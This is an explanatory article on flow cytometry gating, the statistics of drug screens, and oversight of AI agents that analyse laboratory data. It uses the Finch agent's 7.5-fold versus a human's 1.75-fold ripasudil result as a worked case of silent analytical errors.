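# AI agents that analyse laboratory data: overseeing their gating and statistical choices

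## Flow cytometry, gating and AI analysis agents

Flow cytometry is a laboratory method for measuring cells one at a time. A narrow stream of liquid carries the cells through laser beams, and detectors record how much light each cell scatters and how brightly it fluoresces. The method dates from the 1960s. Immunologists use it to count each type of cell in blood, and drug developers use it to see how a compound affects cells in a dish. The machine measures hundreds to thousands of cells per second, so even a small experiment produces far more rows of data than anyone could read.

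To get an answer from the table, someone then has to choose which rows to treat as real cells and how bright a cell must be to count as positive. For decades, people made these choices by drawing outlines on a screen with a mouse. Some laboratories now give the job to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs its own analysis code.

### From a well of cells to an FCS file

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a drug makes immune cells swallow more particles. A technician grows the cells in a plate with 96 small wells, adds the drug to some of the wells, then adds tiny beads that carry a fluorescent dye. The more beads a cell swallows, the brighter it glows. The technician also stains the cells with a second dye that marks dead ones, and with an antibody that carries a third dye and sticks to a protein on the cell type under study. Cytometrists call such a protein a marker.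 CD3, for instance, marks T cells, and CD4 and CD8 separate the two main kinds of T cell.

The cytometer draws up the contents of one well. Each particle that crosses the laser produces a pulse of light. Forward scatter (FSC) rises roughly with the particle's size, side scatter (SSC) rises with the graininess of its interior, and each of the other detectors picks up one band of colour. The machine records every particle as one event, whether it is a cell, a clump of cells or debris. It saves the events in an FCS file, the standard format for flow cytometry, with one row per event, one column per channel (the reading from one detector) and a header that describes the channels.

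*Case study — immunophenotyping PBMC after cardiac arrest*, a tutorial for the Python analysis package omicverse, uses published blood samples from three healthy donors and three patients who had survived a cardiac arrest. Even after each file is reduced to 25,000 events, the six files make a table of 150,000 rows and 16 columns.

Each dye emits a broad range of colours, so some of its light leaks into detectors meant for other dyes. In the worst pair in the omicverse data, the leak is 83%, so one detector picks up almost as much light from the wrong dye as from its own. The colour readings can't be used until this leaked light is removed by a calculation called compensation.

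### The usual gates

A gate is a boundary drawn on the measured values that determines which events are counted. Analysts apply several gates in sequence, each to the events kept by the previous one. The order hardly varies between laboratories. Analysts remove debris, then doublets, then dead cells, and then gate on markers. *Heat-Killed Enterococcus faecalis EF-2001 Promotes Systemic Th1-Skewed Immune Activation*, a study in mice, follows this order closely.

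Debris is small, so it falls in the bottom left corner of a plot of forward against side scatter, where a gate can exclude it. Doublets are pairs of cells that crossed the laser stuck together. Their pulse lasts longer than a single cell's but isn't much taller, so they stand out on a plot of pulse area against pulse height. They matter because a bright cell stuck to a dim one looks like a single bright cell. Dead cells of any type let dye in and stain brightly, so a viability dye can identify them. The remaining gates select the cells that carry the marker of interest.

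In the omicverse data, 91,031 of the 150,000 events fell inside the gate for intact cells, 90,210 of those were alive, and 59,681 of the live cells were T cells. The tutorial has no doublet gate, and an analyst who expects the standard sequence has to notice that it is missing. The usual plot for finding doublets was not available because the tutorial's table has no column for pulse height.

Nothing in an FCS file marks where debris ends and cells begin. When a marker's signal forms two well-separated peaks, everyone would draw the line in the valley between them, but sometimes the signal forms one continuous spread with no obvious dividing point. Drawing gates by hand is nevertheless "still common and best practice", according to *ConvexGating infers gating strategies from clusters in single cell cytometry data*. Analysts can disagree about where the gates belong. Verschoor, Lelic and colleagues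 (2015), in *An Introduction to Automated Flow Cytometry Gating Tools and Their Implementation*, cite estimates that put the variability from human subjectivity as high as 78% when several people share the gating. A laboratory also can't set its gates once and reuse them, because signals shift between runs, machines and sites. *Towards a Cytometry Foundation Model* describes analysts having to recalibrate their gates for each new setting.

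An analyst may also draw whichever gate gives the result they hoped for. *Machine learning-assisted decoding of temporal transcriptional dynamics via fluorescent timer* describes hand-drawn gates as open to confirmation bias. To guard against this, an investigator in the mouse study drew the gates without knowing which animals had received the treatment.

### From gated cells to a p-value

Analysts summarise the gated cells as either a percentage or an MFI. A percentage, such as the share of T cells that carry CD4, means little without its denominator. The same 23,177 CD4 cells in the omicverse data are 39% of the T cells and 15% of all events. MFI stands for mean fluorescence intensity in some papers and median fluorescence intensity in others. The mean and median can differ a good deal because a few extremely bright events raise the mean but barely change the median.

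In the bead experiment, the natural summary is the median bead-channel brightness of the live, single cells. If the median is 1,500 in the drug-treated wells and 1,000 in the control wells, the fold change (treated divided by control) is 1.5. A significance test then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing.

That probability depends on the number of replicates used in the test. A replicate is an independently treated unit, such as a well, an animal or a donor. Twenty thousand cells from one well count as one replicate because they shared the same dose, pipetting and position in the incubator. After quality control, the omicverse comparison had three patients and two healthy donors. The tutorial runs no statistical test because none would be meaningful with so few replicates.

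### What the controls are for

Each control well leaves something out, so that the analyst can see what that thing contributes.

The drug is usually dissolved in a solvent, often DMSO, which can affect cells by itself. Vehicle control wells receive the solvent without the drug. The fold change above uses these wells for comparison because a comparison with untreated cells would include the solvent's effects in the drug's measured effect. No-bead wells contain cells that were never exposed to beads, so any brightness they show in the bead channel comes from another source.

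The other three controls deal with the optics. Unstained cells carry no dye and reveal the cells' own glow, called autofluorescence. Single-stained controls carry one dye each, which lets the analyst measure how far that dye leaks into every other detector and so set the compensation. The expert *Guidelines for the use of flow cytometry and cell sorting* call them essential for any experiment with several colours, and attach conditions: each control must be at least as bright as the real sample, with the same dye and the same instrument settings. A fluorescence-minus-one control contains every stain except one. It shows how bright cells look in the empty channel when all the other dyes are present, and that gives a measured cut-off for the missing stain. It is most useful for the markers that smear. (A no-bead well with all the other stains in it does the same job for the bead channel.)

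The measurements alone do not show which well was which control. That information sits in a well map, usually a spreadsheet that somebody typed.

### Analysis agents and fixed software

Gating software is much older than language models. Programs such as flowDensity, which Verschoor and colleagues describe, apply a person's gating strategy to each file. Others look for clusters of similar events and let the user adjust a few settings. *AutoFlow* provides a point-and-click interface for methods of this kind. Such software can misplace a gate, but a person chose its steps in advance, and a reviewer can read them before any data go in.

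An analysis agent is a language model that writes code, runs it on data, reads the output and repeats until it reports a result. Given the bead experiment and a request to compare drug with vehicle, an agent might first write a few lines of Python that open one FCS file and list its channels. It reads the list, writes code to compensate and plot the events, inspects the plot or summary numbers, and sets a gate. It then sees that the gate has kept only 4% of events and moves it. Dozens of steps later, it reports a fold change and a p-value. *Agentic genomics* describes the same pattern in DNA analysis, where the agent also picks the tools and sets their parameters. The agent chooses its steps during the run, partly in response to the data, and a second run on the same files may take different ones.

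How much an agent decides depends on how people set it up. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), physicists used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to re-analyse open data from the LEP collider. The agents wrote and ran the code, while the physicists set each goal, reviewed each output and made the physics decisions. Finch, the data-analysis agent in a system named Robin, was given more of the judgement when it analysed cytometry files. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes its work as including the gating strategy and the significance test.

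### Silent errors

Code that looks for a file under the wrong name crashes, printing an error message and producing no result. For an agent, a crash is nearly harmless, because the agent reads the message and usually fixes the fault on the next attempt. A silent error is a wrong analytical step that produces a plausible result and no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to correct it.

An agent that misreads the well map can attribute one drug's effect to another. Suppose row A of a plate holds vehicle, row B holds drug X, which does nothing, and row C holds drug Y, which raises bead uptake by half. The agent's code miscounts the header lines of the spreadsheet and shifts every label down by one row, so the drug X wells are labelled as vehicle and the drug Y wells as drug X. Every file opens and every gate looks right, but the report gives drug X a fold change of 1.5 with a small p-value.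 The laboratory then spends three months on the wrong compound.

Applying compensation twice spoils the data but leaves the numbers plausible, so the omicverse software blocks a second application. An agent that writes its own compensation code has no such block unless it writes one. Scripps AI Enablement's *Parse FCS flow-cytometry files for downstream immunophenotyping*, a recipe for using Claude Code on cytometry data, warns of errors even earlier, when the file is read. Code may mistake the time channel for a colour channel, or miss that the machine stopped partway through a sample.

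The omicverse data also contain a fault that nobody introduced deliberately. In one healthy donor's tube, the CD4 and CD8 antibodies had apparently failed to bind, and only three of 15,849 T cells registered as CD4-positive. The code still ran to the end. With that tube included, CD4 cells average 39% of T cells in the healthy donors and 45% in the patients. Without it, the healthy average rises to 59%, which reverses the direction of the comparison. The stain failed at the bench, but averaging over it would be a silent error in the analysis, which only a check of each sample separately would reveal.

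Analysts make similar judgements with other methods, and a poor choice in any of them still produces a number. In RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies of each gene, the analyst decides which rarely seen genes to drop and how to adjust for samples that yielded more RNA overall. Quantitative PCR copies a piece of DNA in cycles and counts how many it takes for the fluorescence to cross a threshold. The analyst picks that threshold and the reference gene for comparison. In spectroscopy, the choices include where to set the baseline under the peaks and which bumps count as peaks.

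### Agents in laboratories in 2026

Data analysis is a large part of what researchers do with AI tools. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in the company's chat and desktop products and 48.1% in Claude Code, although researchers spend only an estimated 27.6% of their working time on it. However, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's ChatGPT use. The difference probably comes partly from the products, since people open a coding agent when they have something to compute.

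The number of AI agents for laboratories has grown. *Meet Biomni* (Ling, 2026) describes a free biomedical agent from a Stanford-led team that turns a plain-language request into a whole research workflow. *Agentic-J* (2026) describes a similar agent for microscope images, which runs in a sealed-off environment where it cannot delete a user's other files. Instrument makers have also launched agents. SelectScience's *Sentira AI powers Chromium analysis* reports that 10x Genomics, which sells single-cell sequencing equipment, has launched one for its own data.

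Anthropic released Claude Science, an application for scientists, in June 2026, and early users ran single-cell RNA sequencing analyses on it. In Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), the epidemiologist Stephen Francis says that one kind of genetic workup takes about a tenth of the time it used to, and his group validated the results independently. This account comes from the vendor, which chose the customer. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed Francis and two other scientists, all of whom planned to keep using the tool. One of them, the neuroscientist Jérôme Lecoq, had found occasional mistakes in its literature reviews and thought that such models had not yet learned to doubt data as scientists do.

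Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google and MIT. Among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The survey recruited through online panels and may over-represent keen users. In the ChatGPT data, scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. They may have checked other results by opening the files themselves, which a chat log would not show.

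The new users of AI analysis tools include the people least equipped to check the output. Auslander (2026) points out in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* that language models have brought advanced computation within reach of bench biologists and clinicians with little training in it, and that the output can look reasonable and be wrong. In cytometry, practical advice has been published faster than it has been tested. Scripps AI Enablement labels its recipe "Proposed", and in June 2026 its curator knew of no documented attempt to run that set-up on a real folder of FCS files and score the outcome.

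## The Robin experiment: an agent and a human analyse the same files

Robin is a system of AI agents that looks for new uses for existing drugs. Its data-analysis agent, Finch, analysed cytometry data from drug screens, from FCS files to p-values, and a human scientist analysed the same files. FutureHouse, a non-profit AI research organisation, described the experiment in a preprint in May 2025, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026. Finch and the scientist both found that ripasudil made retinal cells swallow more particles than the other drugs in its round did. In the first preprint, however, Finch put the increase at 7.5-fold and the scientist put it at 1.75-fold.

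### How Robin arrived at ripasudil

Robin's task was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. One literature agent, Crow, wrote short summaries of published research, and another, Falcon, wrote longer reports on individual drugs. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes how Robin drew ten possible disease mechanisms from Crow's summaries and proposed ways to test them. A language model then ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top proposal was to boost phagocytosis, the process by which a cell swallows particles, in the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE). This layer of cells clears debris from the retina.

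Robin then listed 30 drugs that might do this. People chose which ones to test and did all the bench work. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report testing ten in the first round. Finch's analysis picked out Y-27632, a research compound that blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase. Robin used those results to propose a second set of drugs. The best of them was ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme and which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

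Robin could originally call its tools in any order, but it nearly always used the same order, so the developers rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps. Finch remained a full agent and wrote new code for each dataset. The system ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Both models date from early 2025, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the newest models would do.

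### How Finch works

Finch works in a Jupyter notebook, a document that holds blocks of code with each block's output beneath it. It has only two tools, one to edit and run a block and one to submit its conclusion and end the run. Its instructions follow a pattern called ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Finch can use Python, R and Bash, according to its code repository, FutureHouse's *Finch*.

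Each run takes place in a container, a sealed software environment with a fixed set of analysis libraries. Two runs therefore start with identical software, but they may end with different packages because Finch can install extra ones during a run.

Finch generally set the first gate with flowMeans, an R package that sorts events into clusters, here by their forward and side scatter. The method places a number of centres, assigns each event to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its events, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Finch then chose the cluster most likely to contain the main cell population. If it had chosen a cluster of debris instead, the code would still have run and produced a brightness value for every well.

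The later gates depended more on Finch's judgement. It drew scatter plots and used them to set the boundaries, separating single cells from doublets by the width and area of each pulse. It then calculated the MFI, here the mean fluorescence intensity, for each well.

FutureHouse released Finch only as a closed beta. According to Data Phoenix's *FutureHouse unveils Finch AI tool for biology research*, its chief executive, Sam Rodriques, said that Finch "makes a bunch of silly mistakes" and compared it to a first-year graduate student. Edison Scientific's *Introducing Edison Analysis* announces a successor, which is open to the public and also does the data analysis for Kosmos, the company's AI scientist.

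### The assay

The assay resembles the bead experiment described earlier. FutureHouse's scientists grew ARPE-19 cells, a laboratory line of human RPE cells, in 96-well plates. Once the cells had covered the bottom of each well, the scientists left them for another seven days to mature. They added a drug, or 0.5% DMSO as the vehicle control, waited an hour, and then incubated the cells with pHrodo beads for three hours.

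The dye on pHrodo beads glows only in acid. Cells digest swallowed material in an acidic compartment called the lysosome, so a swallowed bead lights up, while one stuck to the outside of the cell stays dark. After the three hours, the scientists loosened the cells from the plastic and washed them in a solution containing DAPI, a dye that marks dead cells.

The cytometer drew up the whole contents of each well and recorded at least 4,000 events, except in control wells that held beads but no cells. The preprint gives statistical power as the reason for this minimum. More events make a well's average more precise, but they don't add replicates.

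This was an easy job by the standards of flow cytometry. The experiment used one type of cell and two dyes. Each dye had its own laser, and the detectors were far apart in the spectrum, so little of one dye's light should have reached the other's detector. Finch had no cell types to separate by their markers, and its instructions did not mention compensation. A blood sample with a dozen or more colours would have required many more decisions.

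### What people decided and what Finch decided

The preprint includes an example of the prompt people gave Finch for this kind of analysis. The prompt contains much of what a cytometrist would tell a new colleague, and the table goes through it in order. The beads' glow appears in the channel named after Alexa Fluor 647, a red dye.

| Instruction | Settled by people | Left to Finch |
|---|---|---|
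| Measure the average Alexa Fluor 647 signal in live RPE cells on three plates | The channel and the cells of interest | Whether "average" means mean or median |
| Match wells to drugs with the metadata file, and read the files with fcsparser | The well map and the software for opening files | The code that joins the map to the files |
| Build the gates on the well with DMSO, beads, cells and DAPI | The control well | The position of every gate |
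| Remove debris, dead cells and doublets, preferably with polygons | The gates, the order in which to list them and their shape | The coordinates of each corner |
| Exclude all debris, but keep the singlet gate "not too strict" | Which mistake to avoid at each gate | How strict is too strict |
| Aim for a reasonable percentage of gated events, then check two other control wells | The check | What counts as "reasonable" or "comparable" |
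| Look for differences between plates and, if there are any, normalise with the DMSO control | The reference for a correction | Whether the plates differ, and which correction to use |
| Save the signal intensities in a CSV file | The form of the output | The layout of the file |
| Test which drugs raise the signal above the control, preferably with Dunnett's test | The comparison and the recommended test | What the test counts as a replicate |
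| Draw a bar chart with standard errors and asterisks, without the controls | The form of the chart | Little beyond its appearance |
| Do not stop early, and process every file | The scope of the work | Whether the work is complete |

Dunnett's test compares several treatments with one shared control. It adjusts for the higher chance of a false positive when making twenty comparisons instead of one. Finch and the human analyst both used the test, but people had recommended it for Finch's analysis, so this match is no evidence of good statistical judgement by Finch.

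The preprint acknowledges that Finch relies on prompts from domain experts. FutureHouse's researchers also tried many wordings of the instructions, and the final instruction not to stop early looks like a response to runs that had stopped early. This human input qualifies the claim by Rodriques and colleagues that Robin produced the data analyses autonomously. The opening of *Put the Lab in the Loop* limits the human contribution to naming diseases and running experiments. The article later adds that people tell Robin which type of analysis to carry out, but the prompt specified considerably more than the type.

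The prompt still left important decisions to Finch. It gives no threshold for deciding that the plates differ, and that decision can change the value for every well. It also does not specify whether to divide by the DMSO signal or subtract it, which changes what a later ratio means.

The check on the gates is also incomplete because it covers only control wells. A drug that changes the size or shape of cells can push them out of a gate drawn on cells that look untreated. To detect this, Finch would have had to compare the share of events kept in the drug wells with the share kept in the DMSO wells, but the prompt does not include that comparison.

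The instruction to leave the controls out of the final plot makes the result harder to check, because a reader who sees only the drug bars cannot calculate a fold change. The human's charts were more informative, showing the normalised signal, the signal relative to DMSO and the number of cells that had passed every gate. The cell count matters because a toxic drug may leave too few cells for a reliable average.

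### 7.5-fold, 1.89-fold and 1.75-fold

The human analyst's method was close to Finch's. The analyst selected the main cell population, then single cells, then live cells, and finally used the no-bead control to remove background from the bead channel. Finch's prompt lists dead cells before doublets, the reverse of the analyst's order. The order has no effect if the boundaries stay the same, because an event must pass every gate to count. But it can affect where the analyst draws those boundaries, since each gate changes what the analyst sees when drawing the next one.

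In the first preprint, the average bead signal in the ripasudil wells was 7.5 times that in the DMSO wells by Finch's analysis and 1.75 times by the human's. Finch's ratio was more than four times the human's.

Background removal is the only difference in method that the preprint identifies, and it is an unlikely explanation because the preprint also reports that the background "proved minimal".

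The figure in the *Nature* paper is much lower: a 1.89-fold increase over DMSO, as quoted in Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). *Put the Lab in the Loop* also gives 1.89 for Robin, and 1.75 for the human. The human's figure did not change, while the agent's fell by about three quarters, to within 8% of the human's. The figure to cite is 1.89 because it is the peer-reviewed one.

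Neither article mentions the earlier figure of 7.5 or explains the change. FutureHouse's and Edison Scientific's announcements of the *Nature* paper contain no effect sizes. Meanwhile, the old figure has spread. BGR's *This AI System Found A Potential Cure For Blindness* says that ripasudil raised phagocytosis 7.5 times.

The lesson about agents depends on why the two figures differ. If someone found a mistake in Finch's code, then 7.5 was a silent error that reached a public preprint. If Finch reanalysed the files with different but equally reasonable settings, then the result depends heavily on the settings. If the researchers changed how they defined the fold change, that would be less troubling, though the preprint's readers would still have needed to know. The published accounts of the two figures give no reason to prefer any of these explanations.

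A few intermediate numbers from each analysis would probably show where the two results diverged. The most useful would be the share of events kept by each gate, the average brightness of each DMSO and ripasudil well, and any correction applied to the plates. Some of the material for this check is public. Ecosyste.ms' *Robin*, a catalogue entry for the project's code, describes a notebook with a full example of the data analysis and the parameters used in the paper. The entry also shows that Robin saves a consensus result formed from repeated Finch runs. A reader would also need the separate runs to see how much they differed.

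The figure of 1.75 came from one scientist, and experienced cytometrists often disagree about gates. Nobody knew in advance how much ripasudil should raise the signal either, so 1.75 should not be treated as the correct answer. The comparison measures how closely Finch matched a person, not how accurate it was. *Put the Lab in the Loop* quotes a passage in which FutureHouse's researchers refer to "the inherently ambiguous nature of biological data interpretation" and note that both people and AI can reach different conclusions from one run to the next.

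Even so, the human analysis was valuable, because a 7.5-fold increase is not absurd and someone who saw only Finch's result might have had no reason to question it. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist who had no part in the work, doubted the claim of full automation and stressed the need for human oversight and validation (Tran, *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*). The *Nature* paper, as quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, estimates that Robin cuts the intellectual work of a discovery cycle from 872–937 human hours to less than two. Human checking takes time, which reduces that saving.

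### Where the two analyses agreed

Finch and the human agreed that ripasudil increased the bead signal and was the best drug in its round. For Y-27632, the leading drug in the first round, they also agreed on the size of the effect, which *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives as a nearly twofold increase in both analyses.

Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions from the same raw data. They did confirm the direction of the effect and the top drug, but that would have been equally true when Finch's figure was 7.5. Readers need the figures from both analyses to judge whether the size of the effect was confirmed.

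Agreement on the top drug may be enough for choosing the next experiment, since a laboratory with either result would have taken ripasudil forward. The size of the effect matters when comparing ripasudil with Y-27632, which gave a nearly twofold increase. A 7.5-fold increase would be a major improvement on that, whereas 1.89-fold is about the same. The figures for the two drugs come from different rounds, so they are not directly comparable, and Clinical Laboratory International reports that ripasudil outperformed an earlier candidate in follow-up testing. But the margin must be far smaller than the first preprint suggested.

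The doses further complicate the ranking. The researchers tested each drug at a single concentration taken from the literature, choosing the highest where there were several. They used 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632, so the larger dose might explain some of ripasudil's lead. No analysis of these files could rule that out, or rule out a mistake at the bench, such as a drug pipetted into the wrong well. Such a mistake would affect both analyses, so they could agree on a wrong answer.

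Finch had fewer decisions to make in the RNA sequencing experiment, which looked for genes that respond to Y-27632. A person sorted the raw reads and matched them to the human genome. Finch then compared treated and untreated cells across six samples with DESeq2, a standard package that handles normalisation and significance testing. Finch picked out ABCA1 as a candidate, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Clinical Laboratory International reports a threefold increase in the gene's activity. A human analysed this experiment too. Two analysts are less likely to differ when they use an established package than when they draw gates from plots, although someone still has to choose the samples, the comparison and the cut-offs.

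### The follow-up in primary human cells

ARPE-19 cells have been grown in laboratories for decades and may behave differently from cells in the eye, so the later work included primary cells, which are taken directly from human tissue. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) reports validation in primary human RPE stem cells, as does an update that Rodriques and colleagues added to their announcement. Neither names the validated drug or gives the size of the effect.

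Both announcements also highlight KL001, an experimental drug that nobody had used in humans. Robin proposed it as a way to boost phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm.

A positive result in primary cells makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one cell line. It cannot show whether Finch analysed the original files correctly, because a drug can work in new cells even if Finch overstated its effect in the original ones. Checking the analysis requires the original files and the code that Finch ran on them. Nature Asia notes that the proposed treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

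## Reading the files and setting the gates

The difference between Finch's 7.5 and the human analyst's 1.75 could have arisen at any step between the raw file and the average brightness of a well. Before the first gate, the code has to find the right channel, match each file to its well, remove leaked light and rescale the values, and any of these steps can introduce a silent error.

### Errors before the first gate

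Each channel in an FCS file has two names, one for the detector and one for the marker. In the omicverse data, the channel with the detector name FITC-A has the marker name CD3, which is the protein its antibody stains. Somebody types in the marker names, so they can be wrong or missing. Finak, Langweiler and colleagues (2016), in *Standardizing Flow Cytometry Immunophenotyping Analysis from the Human ImmunoPhenotyping Consortium*, compared gating across nine laboratories. They excluded one because it had mislabelled the markers in its files and nobody could match them to the agreed stains, though another passage of the paper gives a missing marker as the reason. An agent in the same position might pick the channel that looks most likely and report the brightness of the wrong protein.

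Code can also choose the wrong files. *Automated analysis of bacterial flow cytometry data with FlowGateNIST* (Ross, 2021) describes a Python package that sorts files by words in their names. A name containing "blank" means a sample without cells, a name containing "bead" means a calibration sample, and every other file ending in ".fcs" counts as cells. The rule is sensible for bacteria, but in the bead-uptake experiment a technician might well put "beads" in the file name of every treated well, and by default the package would leave all of those wells out of the cell samples. A search for ".fcs" also misses data from some cytometers, which save files ending in ".lmd". Agents write rules like these themselves. They may also write a loop that skips any file it can't open, and if the skipped files are three of the vehicle wells, the final bar chart won't show that they are missing.

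An agent's code can match files to the wrong wells even when every entry in the well map is correct. Computers usually sort file names as text, which puts well A10 straight after A1 and before A2. If the map lists the wells in numerical order and the code pairs it with the sorted files line by line, eleven of the twelve wells in each row get the wrong label. The row letters stay right, so the drug labels are still correct if the plate has one drug per row, but if it has one drug per column, they are correct only in the first column.

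Sometimes the fault lies in the instrument or the stain. In *An optimized spectral flow cytometry pipeline for longitudinal blood leukocyte immunophenotyping*, Gosling, Price and colleagues (2026) tracked a cytometer for about 32 months with calibration beads and single-dye controls. On one date both measures departed sharply from their usual pattern, which coincided with a corrupted instrument file that the machine's quality check had not flagged. On another date the beads looked normal but one dye's spectrum had changed, which suggested that the dye was breaking down. An agent that receives only the sample files can't compare the beads with the dye controls.

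### Compensation and rescaling

Light from different dyes simply adds up in a detector, so a matrix can describe the leakage:

observed = true × S

Here "true" is a row of numbers with one entry per dye, and "observed" is a row with one entry per detector. S is the spillover matrix, which has a row for each dye and a column for each detector. Each entry gives the dye's signal in that detector as a share of its signal in its own. Analysts estimate S from the single-stained controls and then run the equation backwards with the inverse matrix:

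true = observed × S⁻¹

Suppose a cell carries 1,000 units of dye A and no dye B, and 20% of dye A's signal spills into channel B. The detectors read 1,000 in channel A and 200 in channel B. If the laboratory counts any cell above 150 in channel B as positive, this cell is a false positive. Compensation subtracts 20% of the channel A reading from the channel B reading, which gives 200 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 0.

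If the code skips compensation, every cell as bright as this one in A also counts as positive for B. If it compensates twice, it can miss true positives. A cell with 1,000 units of dye A and 300 of dye B reads 500 in channel B at first, 300 after one round of compensation and 100 after a second, which is below the cut-off. Code can also read the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. For the cell without dye B, that subtracts 40 units from channel A and leaves all 200 in channel B.

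An agent also has to decide which compensation matrix to trust. *AliGater*, the software that Ekdahl, Lamarca Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2023) developed for large studies, applies either the matrix stored in the FCS file or one that the user supplies. It does not calculate one, so if the stored matrix is poor, its errors carry into the results. Le Lann, Jouve and colleagues (2020), in *Standardization procedure for flow cytometry data harmonization in prospective multicenter studies*, had a single operator check the matrices for blood data from 2,559 people and 11 cytometers, and adjust them where necessary. In the nine-laboratory study, one laboratory's samples seemed to have faulty compensation between two markers, and its proportions of several CD8 T cell subsets differed drastically from those of the other laboratories. Finak and colleagues could spot this because the other laboratories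 had measured the same donors' cells, a comparison that a laboratory working alone does not have.

Compensation leaves many readings below zero. A cell without dye B should read exactly zero, but detector noise scatters the values to either side. These negative values are normal data, but they have no logarithm. The usual Python function returns "not a number" for them with at most a warning, and the usual table software then omits those entries from its averages. Suppose 1,000 cells include 150 positives and 400 with readings below zero. Taking the logarithm removes the 400, which raises the share of positives from 15% to 25% (150 of 600). Wells with more dim cells lose more of them, so the size of the error varies across the plate.

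The standard remedy is a curve that behaves like a logarithm for bright cells and like a straight line near zero. One such curve is the inverse hyperbolic sine, or arcsinh:

y = arcsinh(x / c) = ln( x/c + √( (x/c)² + 1 ) )

The constant c, called the cofactor, sets where the scale changes from linear to logarithmic. With c = 150, a common choice for fluorescence, a reading of −40 becomes −0.26, 200 becomes 1.10 and 1,000 becomes 2.60. With c = 5, which suits a different kind of cytometer, readings of −40 and 40 become −2.8 and 2.8. One cluster of negative cells then looks like two with a gap at zero, and software that looks for gaps may put the gate there.

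A gate also applies only to the scale on which it was drawn. OmicVerse's *Gates, the gating strategy, and reading the numbers* notes that the same corner points select different cells on linear and logicle axes (logicle is another scale that handles negative values). If an agent reads a cut-off of 2.6 from an arcsinh plot and applies it to the untransformed data, it counts every cell above 2.6 units as positive instead of only those above about 1,000.

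### How code sets a gate

An agent can set a gate by eye. It draws a scatter plot, reads off the corners of a polygon and writes them into its code as fixed numbers, as Finch did for its later gates. Every well then gets the same boundary, even when the cells shift on the plot. *Automation of flow cytometry data analysis with elastic image registration* describes the same problem with gates that people draw once and apply to a batch, because somebody still has to look at every file to confirm that each gate is in the right place.

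The alternative is to let an algorithm find the boundary in the data. Finch's first gate uses a form of k-means, which always returns as many clusters as the user requests. It is designed to minimise the sum of squared distances between events and their cluster centres, which works badly for small populations. For example, a sample might contain 9,900 dim cells and 100 bright ones centred five units higher, each group with a standard deviation of 1. If the user asks for two clusters, separating the dim cells from the bright ones leaves a sum of about 10,000, while splitting the dim cells down the middle leaves only about 5,400. So k-means cuts the dim population in half and groups the bright cells with the upper half.

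A mixture model treats the data as a sum of overlapping clouds, usually bell-shaped, and adjusts the position, width and size of each cloud until the sum fits. It can describe a small, tight population beside a large, wide one. Ross's package first fits clouds, typically eight for *E. coli* work, to a control tube of buffer without cells. It then holds those background clouds fixed and adds new ones for the cells. The fitting can get stuck on a poor answer, so the package repeats it from several random starting points and from saved earlier fits, then keeps the best result.

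Mixture models can still go wrong. According to *FlowLOT* (Pathan, Shifat-E-Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), their results depend on the starting values and the number of clouds, and their estimates can be biased if the real populations don't have the assumed shape. But a simpler gate can be worse. When Ross tried one that used only the heights of the two scatter pulses, it undercounted single cells and completely missed a subpopulation with slightly lower fluorescence.

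For a single marker, the simplest algorithm smooths the histogram and cuts at the lowest point between two peaks, much as a person would. If there is only one peak, the software may cut at a chance dip in the noise or use a default that the user has never seen.

*OpenCyto* (Finak, Frelinger and colleagues, 2014) describes software that combines these methods through a template, a text table that lists each population, its parent population, its markers and the algorithm to use. A user can therefore choose a density minimum for a clear marker and a special method for a rare population. The template contains no coordinates, because the software calculates them from each dataset. Anyone who applies the same template to the same files should get the same gates. According to the paper, users can reuse a template on new files only if the instrument settings stay under control and the stains don't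 vary too much. The team tested the software on 470 files from an HIV vaccine trial and got gates very similar to the ones people had drawn.

| Method | If the population shifts | If it is rare | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed polygon | The gate stays put and cuts off part of the population | It works if another sample shows where to draw | It counts stray events inside the boundary |
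| K-means | The centre moves with the cells | The cells merge into a larger cluster | Another population splits to make up the number |
| Mixture model | The cloud usually moves with the cells | A wider cloud may absorb them | The spare cloud fits some other feature |
| Density minimum | The cut moves with the valley | There may be no second peak and so no valley | The cut lands on a chance dip or a default |
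| Template | It depends on the algorithm for that gate | The user can specify a rare-cell method | The software may still define a gate and report a count |

With clustering, the code must also identify what each cluster contains. Cluster numbers are arbitrary and can change from one file to the next, so an agent that writes "keep cluster 2" after inspecting the first file may keep the debris in the second.

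Algorithms that adapt the gate to each file handle instrument drift well, but they can also hide a shift caused by the drug. If the code sets the gate in each well so that the brightest 2% of that well's cells are positive, every well will have 2% positive cells whatever the drug does. To avoid this, an analyst can set the gate from control wells or from all the files together, then apply the same boundary to every well. Ross's package takes the second approach, pooling the cell files in a batch.

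### How the cut-off changes the effect

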